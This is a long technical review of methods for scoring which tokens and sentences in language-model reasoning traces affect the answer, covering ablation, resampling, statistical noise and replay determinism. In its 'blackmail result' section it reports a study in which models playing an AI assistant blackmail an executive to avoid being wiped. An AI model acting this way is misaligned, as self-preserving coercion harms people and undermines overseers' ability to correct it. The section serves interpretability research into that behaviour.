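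Zhao, He and colleagues used the scores to shorten reasoning traces, then trained models on the shortened traces so that they would reason more briefly. Running the model once for every token was too slow, so they estimated necessity and sufficiency with gradients and combined the two scores, giving necessity a weight of 0.6. When they kept half the tokens for training, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 45.0% on a set of harder mathematics problems with the combined score and 37.5% with sufficiency alone. When they kept 80%, it reached 49.6% with the combined score and 46.2% with necessity alone.

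Ideally, researchers would choose the group of tokens that best supports the answer, instead of scoring tokens separately and keeping the top ones. But there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 tokens out of 100, which is too many to test. Separate scores don't handle copies well. If "12" appears twice and either copy is enough to support the answer, ranking by necessity alone could discard both, since neither is necessary while the other remains. Ranking by sufficiency alone could keep both when one would do.

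### True and decorative steps

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (October 2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues use a test that weakens a step's possible backups before scoring the step. They treat each sentence as a step and call it "true thinking" if it affects the model's answer and "decorative" if it hardly does.

To score a step, they cut the trace off just after it, add "The final result is", and measure the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after its full reasoning. They do this four times, once for each combination of original or changed numbers in the step and in the earlier text. Each change adds or subtracts 1, 2 or 3 and leaves the wording the same. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

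Suppose the pens trace includes a check, "4 + 4 + 4 = 12". The probabilities of 17 in this table are invented.

| Earlier text | Check as written | Check changed to "6 + 3 + 5 = 13" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 5 × 3 = 14 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The first row measures necessity. Changing the check has little effect because the earlier calculation already gives the right price. The second row comes closer to measuring sufficiency. When the earlier calculation is wrong, a correct check often still leads to the right answer. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two absolute differences, which is 0.21 here. Leave-one-out would have scored the check at only 0.02, making it look decorative.

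A later version of the study covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. Steps with a score of 0.005 or less count as decorative. On a standard set of mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On harder competition problems, the average score for a 7-billion-parameter model was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, whereas Gao's impression in 2023 was that larger models ignored parts of their reasoning more often.

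Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one case, a model simplified an expression to cot x and then verified the result. Corrupting the numbers in the verification changed the answer's probability by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier text was intact.

When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing high-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 shortened traces. Its average reasoning on the mathematics set fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper describes this as a 66% cut, but 66% is roughly the share of tokens that remained.

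They also tested whether the score corresponds to anything in the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations of decorative steps from those of true-thinking steps, and added the difference to the activations at steps containing a wrong number that the model had been ignoring. When they did this at the most responsive layer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the difference led to a wrong answer in 18% of cases, and increasing the model's attention to the step did so in 25%.

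"Decorative" is still too strong for some low-scoring steps. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the score leaves out the step's effect on later reasoning. A plan such as "First find the cost of the pens" doesn't help a model that has to answer at once, but *Thought Anchors* found that plans have some of the largest effects when the model is free to continue. Changing the earlier numbers also leaves the question intact, and a model that can solve the problem from the question alone may not need any of the steps. A low score shows only that the step made little difference to an immediate answer under the two conditions tested.

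### When the model writes the content again

Regeneration can also create redundancy, because the model may restore what the researcher removed. Suppose we delete "3 × 4 = 12." and let the model continue. The product appears elsewhere in 90% of rollouts, and 95% of those end in 17. It never appears in the other 10%, and 60% of those end in 17. The overall chance of 17 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, so the deletion appears to lower the chance by only 0.035. The drop is 0.35 in the rollouts where the product never appears.

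The drop of 0.035 is the total effect of deleting the sentence, and it is small because the model would usually have made up for the loss. The drop of 0.35 comes closer to measuring the importance of the sentence's content.

Macar and colleagues measure how stubbornly content returns with a score they call resilience.

1. Remove the target sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar in meaning to the target.
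3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score, remove that sentence and let the model continue from there.
4. Repeat until no sentence is similar enough, or until the process reaches a fixed limit.

The threshold is the median similarity measured by a text-embedding model. A resilience of zero means the content didn't return after the first removal.

They then compute what they call counterfactual++ importance, using only rollouts in which the content never returns:

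importance++(Sᵢ) = KL[P(A′ | no Tⱼ ≈ Sᵢ for any j ≥ i) ‖ P(A)]

Sᵢ is the target sentence, Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of the new text, A is the decision with the target sentence in place, and A′ is the decision after it is removed. The score resembles Halpern's treatment of the thrown rocks. If the model stated the product only once in its original trace, a later restatement is a backup that was never used, and the score keeps it from being used.

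The resemblance isn't exact, because the method selects rollouts instead of holding a variable fixed. In some of the rollouts that never state the cost of the pens, the model may have misread the question, and those rollouts would often have gone wrong anyway. Misreading could therefore account for part of the 0.35.

The method also removes only the copies that come after the target, so if an earlier sentence had already given the price, it would stay in every rollout. The True-Thinking Score has the opposite gap, since it corrupts the numbers before a step and cuts off everything after it. Neither method removes the question, which can back up any step in the trace.

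### The blackmail result

In the blackmail scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive, Kyle, plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 blackmail traces from each of four open models and sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

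With ordinary regeneration, all kinds of sentence had similar importance. Differences appeared when the researchers used only rollouts in which the removed content did not reappear. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the near-zero KL divergences mentioned earlier (about 0.001 to 0.003), while sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, scored higher. Self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove in all four models, with a resilience of about 1 to 4.

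The method itself partly causes the contrast with plans. A model that threatens Kyle has usually written down a plan to do so first, so when the researchers keep only rollouts without anything similar to the plan, they also select rollouts in which the model chose another course. A high score for plans is therefore not very surprising. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because the same selection could have produced a difference there but didn't.

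The null result is also strengthened by the labelling rules, which counted plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation and so should have raised that category's score. When the researchers inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, the blackmail rate barely changed. So these sentences seem unnecessary for the blackmail, and adding them doesn't seem to be enough to increase it.

This is good evidence that the models could blackmail Kyle without writing that they wanted to survive, but much weaker evidence about whether they were acting to avoid being wiped. Every rollout started from the same emails about the wipe, and the model had instructions to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. If the prompt had already supplied the motive, removing or inserting a sentence that repeated it would have little effect. Earlier sentences about survival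 also stayed in the trace when the researchers removed a later one.

Macar and colleagues call this a null result and don't consider it definitive, since a model's internal states may differ from what it writes. They also suggest that the sentences are more after-the-fact rationalisations than causes. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a sentence can accurately state a real motive without adding to that motive's effect on the decision. A more direct test of the motive would change the prompt so that Alex no longer faces a wipe, keep the compromising emails, and compare how often the model makes threats.

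### Tokens, spans or sentences

The unit of ablation determines which backups a test can remove. Single tokens give the finest detail, and the model generates text one token at a time. One token can decide an answer, as when a model writes the wrong digit. But tokens often depend on their neighbours for meaning, and a model can predict a missing piece of a word from the rest. Qin and colleagues use whole words because models split text into tokens differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token.

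Spans keep a number or an equation together, so a researcher can mask all of "125" at once. They suit traces full of arithmetic, where simple rules can find the expressions. In ordinary prose, it is less clear where a span should start and end. Khandoga and colleagues also found that longer spans tend to score higher because they remove more text.

Sentences usually express a complete thought, so researchers can label them by function and check whether their meaning returns later. Doing this for a token such as "the" would make little sense. A text also has far fewer sentences than tokens, so researchers can run many rollouts for each sentence. But a sentence's score doesn't show which part of it mattered. "So the pens cost 12" might influence the answer through its number or by signalling that the multiplication is finished.

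Larger units don't remove redundancy, because a trace can repeat whole sentences. To be sure of finding every backup, we would have to test combinations. The table shows how many edited texts this would take for a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, the averages in *Thought Anchors*.

| What the researcher masks | By sentence | By token |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone | 144 | 4,200 |
| Every pair | 10,296 | 8.8 million |
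| Every group of three | 487,344 | 12.3 billion |
| Every combination | about 10⁴³ | about 10¹²⁶⁴ |

With regeneration, 100 rollouts for every pair of sentences would total about a million. Removing sentences in pairs would still miss the effect of a number that appears in three sentences, because one copy would always remain.

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination, but a researcher can estimate them from randomly chosen removal orders. For 144 sentences, 200 orders would take about 28,800 runs. A researcher can also check for backups with only about two runs per unit, by scoring each unit once when it is removed from the full trace and once when it is added to a fully masked one. Either copy of "12" scores 0 in the first test and 0.35 in the second, which suggests that it has a backup. However, the second score is more likely to include the effect of the masking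 itself, because a trace with almost everything masked is a very unnatural input.

Most combinations of words may not matter. Qin and colleagues masked every combination of words in multiple-choice questions, which takes 8,192 inputs for a 13-word question. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the model's outputs closely. But the interactions were sensitive to wording. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt moved the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. In the individual cases they examined, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign or substantially changed in size even when the model's answer stayed the same, and across all their samples the majority did. A joint score measured on one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the score on another.

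Sometimes the influence is spread so widely that no small group of sentences accounts for it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each they took a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 answers with only the first sentence of the trace in place, 100 with the first two, and so on.

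The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the trace was kept. Scoring the sentences one at a time could make each look unimportant, even though together they made the hinted answer more likely. Testing longer and longer openings of the trace reveals this cumulative effect with only one set of rollouts per sentence.

When a trace repeats a fact, such as the price, a researcher can also treat all mentions of it as one unit and mask them together. A text search finds exact copies, such as the two "12"s. Paraphrases are harder to find, but the links that Wei and colleagues measure between earlier and later parts of a trace can help a researcher choose which sentences to mask together.

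## Sampling noise and imperfect replay

Regeneration estimates a token's total effect from a limited number of rollouts, so every score is partly due to chance. With four rollouts from the original token and four from the replacement, each success rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If one rollout happens to end differently, the score changes by 0.25.

### How many rollouts a score needs

Suppose the true success rates are p and q, and the researcher samples n rollouts per arm, meaning n from each of the two tokens. The standard error of the difference is

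√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

Near even odds with 100 rollouts per arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. A token with no effect could then easily score anywhere between −0.14 and 0.14.

The last column of the table gives the smallest real effect that a test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five.

| Rollouts per arm | Step size | Standard error at even odds | Smallest detectable effect |
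|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | nearly 1 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 392 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports the detectable effects for 50 and 392 rollouts. The minimum detectable effect is largest when the success rate is 50%. With a success rate near 10%, 50 rollouts can detect an effect of about 0.17. Fixed-text ablation has no sampling error if the researcher reads the answer's probabilities directly.

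Scoring a 1,000-token trace with 100 rollouts per token takes 100,000 continuations. These average about 500 tokens each, so the model generates roughly 50 million tokens. Forcing a replacement at every position requires a second set of rollouts, which doubles that total. The total also grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more positions to test and a longer continuation from each. Ko and colleagues ran 64 rollouts per token, which took about 0.6 GPU-hours per trace on grade-school problems and 7.5 on competition problems.

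Testing fewer positions takes less compute but can miss many cliff tokens. When Ko and colleagues compared success rates only at every fourth token, they found 41% of the cliff tokens they had identified by testing every token. They explain that the success rate can drop and recover within those four tokens. Some of the missed cliffs may also have been sampling noise, since one estimate that is off by chance can look like a cliff next to its neighbour but disappear in a wider comparison.

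### A thousand chances to be wrong

If none of the 1,000 tokens in a trace had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 50 false positives. With 100 rollouts per arm and a decision split near 50/50, the largest of the 1,000 measured differences would typically be about 0.24, large enough to make that token look important.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 tokens, it raises the difference needed for significance from 0.14 to about 0.29, so the test also misses many real effects. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) tested 200 candidate tokens for an effect on a model's benchmark results, and none passed the corrected threshold. The paper therefore treats the tokens that passed the uncorrected test as candidates for further study.

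All ten of those effects pointed in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 2 times in 1,000 if the tests were independent. The paper concludes that at least some of the tokens matter, although the results don't show which ones. The tests are probably not independent if they all used the same baseline run, because an unusually good or bad baseline would push all the differences the same way.

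Ko and colleagues build a sampling margin into their definition of a cliff token, but sampling noise can still produce false cliffs. With their 64 rollouts, a token that has no effect would still qualify about 3 times in 1,000 when the odds are near even. They found 709 cliffs in 1,610 traces, fewer than one for every two traces, so this low rate could account for a noticeable share of them.

Pooling rollouts from neighbouring positions works better than testing each position separately. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from each step of a solution to measure how the step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. They assumed that this chance stays constant between a few sudden jumps, which let them pool 1,250 rollouts from a stretch of 25 steps without a jump. In simulations, their method found 73% to 77% of jumps of 0.2 and gave a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 2,000 traces with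 no jumps. Testing each step separately found about 40% of the jumps and gave false alarms in 14% to 25% of traces with no jumps. Correcting the separate tests for multiple comparisons reduced the share of jumps found to 5% or less.

*Forking Fast* saves rollouts in a similar way, but real traces don't always move in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a gradual climb over five steps, their method attributed it to a single step 81% of the time. The method also never detects a change that reverses at the next step.

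Whatever the test, a researcher who picks the highest-scoring tokens should score them again with new rollouts. Their first scores are too high on average, because a token is more likely to be picked when sampling error raises its score.

### Why an inert token gets a positive KL score

A signed score such as the probability drop averages zero for an inert token, because positive and negative errors cancel. KL divergence can't be negative, so sampling errors make its average positive even for an inert token. Suppose both arms draw n rollouts from the same distribution over K possible answers, and answer v has probability pᵥ. Let P̂ᵥ and Q̂ᵥ be the shares of rollouts ending in v in the two arms.

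1. When the shares are close to the true probabilities, KL(P̂ ‖ Q̂) is approximately ½ Σ (P̂ᵥ − Q̂ᵥ)² / pᵥ.
2. The difference P̂ᵥ − Q̂ᵥ averages zero, so its square averages its variance, which is 2pᵥ(1 − pᵥ)/n.
3. Substituting this into the sum gives Σ (1 − pᵥ)/n. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average score is (K − 1)/n.

*Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) describes a standard correction of (K − 1)/(2n) for the error from one sample. Here K is the number of answers and n is the number of rollouts per arm. Two noisy arms double the correction, so with 100 rollouts per arm, an inert token scores 0.01 on average with two answers and 0.05 with six. With two answers, about 5% of inert tokens score above 0.038. The correction was too crude for that paper's purpose because it ignores how evenly the outcomes are spread. It is also a poor approximation for answers that appear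 only a few times.

Adding a constant to every count, the usual fix for zero counts, doesn't remove this bias. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) derives a limit on the remaining bias, which grows with the number of possible answers per rollout.

If the arms have different sizes, m and n, the average is (K − 1)/2 × (1/m + 1/n). When Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence, the arms can be unequal because they discard rollouts in which the model writes nearly the same sentence again. If only 20 of 100 rollouts remain in that arm, the average for an inert sentence with two possible answers rises from 0.01 to 0.03. This bias raises scores most for sentences that the model nearly always repeats. These probably include calculations, so the bias is unlikely to explain why plans scored higher than calculations.

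The most direct control is to draw a second set of rollouts from the original token and score it against the first set. Any score above zero is then noise, and a replacement token's score has to exceed it. A researcher who can't run more rollouts can use the shuffling test that Rauba and colleagues apply to energy distance. Total variation needs the same control because, with two equally likely answers and 100 rollouts per set, it averages about 0.056 even for a token that has no effect.

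### Resuming a run or feeding its text back in

More rollouts can't fix errors in the starting point. To regenerate from the middle of a trace, most researchers feed the earlier text to the model as a new prompt and assume this restores the state in which it wrote the next token. Mathematically, that state depends only on the text, but computers round the result of each addition, so in practice it also depends slightly on the order of the arithmetic. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

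The order of the additions varies with the batch, which is the set of requests the computer processes together. Repeating the same request can therefore give a different result, because other users' requests change the batch. The order also varies with whether the model reads a passage all at once or writes it token by token, so it can change when a trace is fed back in and the model reads text it originally wrote.

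Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured what this does to token scores. He had three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters solve grade-school math problems. He chose tokens where the model was undecided, meaning its top choice was less than 2.7 times as probable as its second. Each score was the success rate after the original token minus the success rate after the best alternative, usually with four rollouts for each. He computed every score in three passes with the same random seeds.

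1. The model resumed from the internal results it had stored while writing the solution.
2. The model did exactly the same again, to show how much the scores vary without any change of method.
3. Matteson cleared the stored results and fed the text in again.

Two passes disagreed on a token if one gave it a positive score and the other gave it zero or a negative score, or the reverse. He left out tokens that scored zero in all three passes. The table compares the second and third passes with the first. "Overlap" is the number of tokens with an absolute score of at least 0.5 in both passes, divided by the number with such a score in at least one.

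| Setting | Disagreement: repeat | Disagreement: re-fed text | Overlap: repeat | Overlap: re-fed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 4 rollouts per arm | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B, 8 rollouts | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B, 16 rollouts | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 7B, one greedy rollout | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 7B trained for reasoning, 4 rollouts | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
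| Phi-4-mini, 4 rollouts | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 7B, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Repeated runs disagreed on the scores of 9% to 23% of tokens. Feeding the text in again changed the scores more often, by 14 to 28 percentage points. The test in the last row used batch-invariant kernels, which are versions of the model's arithmetic routines that always add numbers in the same order. With these, all three passes gave identical results for all 395 tokens tested, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the differences.

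Most disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative score. The sign reversed for 0.5% to 6.2% of scores with re-fed text and 0% to 5.9% in the repeats. The gap between re-feeding and repeating shrinks to between 7 and 21 points if we count only tokens with a nonzero score in the first pass.

The disagreement rates don't show that re-fed scores are less accurate, because two independent sets of four rollouts for an inert token near even odds would disagree about two-thirds of the time by the same rule. The passes agreed more often because they shared random seeds, and re-feeding broke some of the matches between rollouts. A re-fed set is still close to a fair sample for estimating a total effect, and adding rollouts improves the estimate more than restoring the exact state would.

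The exact state matters much more for a claim about one particular run. Re-feeding changed 40% of the greedy scores, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling. The flip test of Ruan and colleagues uses only one greedy continuation per replacement, so it could identify different tokens when repeated.

### Why averages survive and selections don't

Re-feeding changed the average score in Matteson's main setting by only −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006), because increases and decreases in individual scores mostly cancelled out over hundreds of tokens. Conclusions based on average signed scores, such as "numbers score higher than punctuation", are therefore fairly safe. The same isn't true of conclusions based on average absolute scores or KL divergences, because noise pushes those averages up.

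Selection errors don't cancel, because wrongly including one token doesn't make up for wrongly leaving out another. With four rollouts per arm, a change in one rollout can lower a token's score from 0.5 to 0.25 and take it off the list. In every case where the selections differed, at least one of the two scores was within one rollout of the cut-off. Smaller steps between possible scores make selections more consistent, which fits the rise in overlap from 0.68 with four rollouts to 0.90 with 16.

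The study covers one type of task, one version of the software and one type of graphics processor. Its disagreement rates apply to tokens the model was undecided about, and would probably be lower for tokens it was sure of. Matteson never compared two re-fed passes with each other, so the extra disagreement may partly come from how the software groups requests when it reads long texts. He declares an interest because he develops a tool for saving a model's internal state, but his experiments didn't need the tool, and his first recommendation is batch-invariant kernels, which other people developed.

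Those kernels are slower. In an early test by Thinking Machines Lab, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two widely used systems took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The paper's own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast routines but stops the software from switching between them as the batch changes.

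vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for the software that Matteson used, still describes the feature as a beta version and lists the models its developers have tested. Researchers who reach a model through a company's online service usually can't choose its kernels. They can still run every comparison twice and report how often the results differ.

### Agents need their environment back

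As the deleted-file example showed, a fair rerun of an agent needs its environment restored as well as its text. A snapshot can restore the environment, but it may omit part of the state. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator in which many levels require objects to stay in contact for some time. A snapshot has to include how long the objects have already been touching, or the restored run can succeed or fail at a different moment from the original.

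Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added variation. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

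Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored copies with an unedited live run and publishing the rate of agreement, because comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error. Final grades never differed in their test, because the script retried failed tools. A language model might instead change its plan when a tool fails, but the experiment didn't test this.

Random events later in a run can also make an early step look important. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples one step of an agent's run, lets the agent continue, and compares the new outcomes with the original. Suppose an agent greets a customer, then has an even chance of granting an improper refund, and grants it. If we resample the greeting, the refund disappears in half the rollouts, even though the greeting had no influence on it.

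Shah attributes the outcome to the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes it. In the example, that step is the decision to grant the refund. It also works to use rollouts from the original greeting as the baseline, as in ordinary regeneration. Rollouts from the original and redrawn greetings both end in a refund half the time, so the greeting correctly scores zero. Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes, using simulated tools, and did not test tools with real side effects.

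Extra rollouts may also bring less benefit for agents than the formula for sampling error suggests. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trained software engineering agents in environments that can branch into copies. Doubling the number of alternatives sampled at each chosen step improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 21%, compared with the 41% expected if sampling those alternatives were the only source of noise.

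### When text can't reveal even the direction of an effect

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of a model's output, describes when comparing an action with a replacement identifies a causal effect. The researcher must restore everything relevant to what happens next, including hidden parts of the environment, before running each action. Both actions must be possible in that state, and both branches must use the same rules for continuing, stopping, scoring the result and handling randomness. The average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of the original action compared with the replacement. Using the same random numbers in both branches can make the estimate more precise, but it doesn't change what the comparison measures.

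Without restoration, we may not be able to tell from a log of text, actions and outcomes whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which we can illustrate with an agent that ships orders from a north or a south warehouse. Stock levels influence the agent's choice but never appear in the log. The agent uses each warehouse half the time, and every order arrives. Two different situations would produce this log.

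| Situation | How the agent chooses | Success if always north | Success if always south | Effect of choosing north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North always has stock, south has it half the time | South whenever south has stock | 100% | 50% | +½ |
| South always has stock, north has it half the time | North whenever north has stock | 50% | 100% | −½ |

No analysis of the log can distinguish the two situations, however many orders it contains, because the agent never tries a warehouse without stock. A researcher could distinguish them by restoring the stock levels from before each order and forcing the other choice. Rerunning old orders against today's stock would measure the choice's effect under today's conditions, which could have the opposite sign.

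## Whether high-scoring tokens are the ones that matter

A precise, repeatable score can still pick out the wrong tokens. Researchers don't know for certain which tokens caused a real model's decision, so they test importance scores indirectly. They compare the scores with those from another method, damage the top-scoring tokens, or use the scores in training and see whether the model improves. A score can pass any of these tests for reasons that have little to do with causation.

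### Do masking scores find the tokens that flip the answer?

Li and colleagues compared their masking scores with the second-choice version of the flip test on 500 solutions. They labelled a token causal if replacing it made a right answer wrong. They then ranked the tokens by masking score and measured recall, the share of causal tokens that appear in the top part of the ranking. A random ranking would have about 10% of the causal tokens in its top 10%.

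At every cut-off, the masking scores found the largest share of the causal tokens, the gradient scores came second, and entropy was well behind both. Among the methods of reading the answer, the answer-span average had the highest recall and joint answer likelihood the lowest, the same order as in the training results. Recall doesn't depend on chance variation between training runs, so it is better evidence for that order than the small gaps in accuracy.

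The agreement is informative because the flip test, unlike masking, inserts a real token and regenerates the later text. If a token scored highly only because padding disrupted the model, we wouldn't expect a real replacement to flip the answer.

Entropy is a weak baseline, though, as Ruan and colleagues' results had already suggested. Many of their critical tokens were numbers, so a rule that ranked every number first might also have high recall. Comparing masking with such a rule would show how much it adds.

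Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose 10% of tokens are causal and all of them rank in the top 60%, the share that got extra credit in Li and colleagues' training. Recall is then perfect, but five out of six tokens with extra credit aren't causal.

### Why two sound methods can disagree

Bogdan and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how one sentence in a trace affects a later one. In attention suppression, they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to the earlier sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later token changed. In resampling, they generated continuations from the original sentence and from a substitute with a different meaning, then measured how much more often a sentence with the later one's meaning appeared after the original.

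The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27), and the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34. A third measure, based on attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, had a correlation of 0.22 with the resampling effects, but a sentence's position in the trace also affects that measure.

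These correlations look low, but even two perfectly accurate methods wouldn't reach 1, because attention suppression measures a direct effect and resampling measures a total effect. In the pens example, the first "12" has almost no direct effect on the answer but a large total effect, so the two methods should disagree about it.

Sampling error lowers the correlation further. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they don't change the scores' covariance, but they increase the variance of each score. The measured correlation is therefore

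r(measured) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores' reliabilities, meaning the share of each score's variance that comes from real differences between sentences. Suppose the true direct and total effects have a correlation of 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. The measured correlation is then 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.30, with nothing wrong in either method. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations. A researcher can estimate reliability by scoring the same sentences twice with new rollouts.

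The higher correlation for nearby sentences fits this explanation, because there is less text between them to carry indirect effects. Distance is unlikely to be the main reason the two measures agree, since the correlation rose when Bogdan and colleagues compared only close pairs. It could still produce some of the agreement, because close sentences probably affect one another more by either measure.

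High agreement between two methods can also mislead. If both insert the same unnatural blank, they may agree because the blank disturbs the model in the same places. A stricter comparison measures the same effect in different ways, for example by scoring direct effects first with padding and then with plausible replacement words.

### Damaging the top-scoring tokens

A destructive test edits the tokens that a method ranks highest and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random edits. Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *TIDE* on scores that they use in training and compute without ablation. For each position in a successful solution, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. They multiply this distance by the entropy there, so a token scores highly only if the model was both uncertain and far from the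 reference.

The experiment used 500 successful solutions containing 412,000 tokens in total. Perturbing the highest-scoring 5% of tokens, about 41 per solution, lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points, while perturbing a random 5% lowered it by 3.2 points. If each solution counted once, these drops correspond to 88 and 16 lost solutions.

The gap is large, but part of it may come from how the test perturbs tokens. The paper describes perturbation as masking or resampling a token and doesn't specify which one this test used. Resampling changes high-entropy tokens more often than low-entropy ones. If the model would pick another token half the time at the top positions and 5% of the time at random ones, resampling would change about 20 tokens in the first group and two in the second. Random tokens with the same entropy as the top ones would make a fairer control.

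The result also applies to the 41 tokens as a group. A single influential token could account for a lost solution, and the other 40 might be harmless.

Zhang and colleagues also labelled individual tokens as pivotal in two ways. They had a judge model mark important steps, and they masked or resampled a token and solved the problem again to see whether the outcome flipped. The full score ranked a randomly chosen pivotal token above a randomly chosen non-pivotal one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for distance from the reference alone and 62% for attention weights.

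The labels are hard to reconcile with the destructive test. About 15% of tokens were labelled pivotal, so a random 5% of a solution should contain about six pivotal tokens. If changing any one of those six reliably flipped the outcome, the random edits would have caused a drop of far more than 3.2 points. Many of the labelled tokens must either flip the outcome only occasionally or have been labelled pivotal by the judge model without affecting the outcome.

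A destructive test is circular when it uses the same perturbation as the score. Suppose a researcher ranks tokens by how much padding them lowers the answer's probability, then pads the top 5% and reports that accuracy fell. The selection rule almost guarantees that result. If padding a comma disturbs the model, as it did in Kim and colleagues' film review example, the comma gets a high score, and padding it again in the test helps lower accuracy. The test can still show that the scores are repeatable and that the effects don't cancel when combined, but it can't detect errors caused by the padding.

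The score in *TIDE* avoids this problem because it doesn't use perturbations. But the destructive test and the labels based on flipped outcomes are nearly the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. For a masking score, the simplest remedy is to choose tokens with one kind of edit and test them with another, as Li and colleagues did.

### What better training shows

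Li and colleagues trained three models with several ways of dividing credit among tokens. The table shows average benchmark scores. For the two larger models, the average includes single-attempt and best-of-32 results.

| Model | Even credit | Random weights | Entropy weights | Gradient scores | Masking scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
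| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 49.7 |

Masking scores ranked first for all three models and random weights never helped, so giving tokens unequal credit doesn't by itself explain the gains. The consistent ranking across models is better evidence than the gap in any one model.

The next table gives the accuracy that Khandoga and colleagues measured on grade-school problems, averaged over three runs, including their control with inverted scores.

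| Model | Even credit | Span scores | Random weights | Inverted scores | p-value, span scores against even credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 0.002 |
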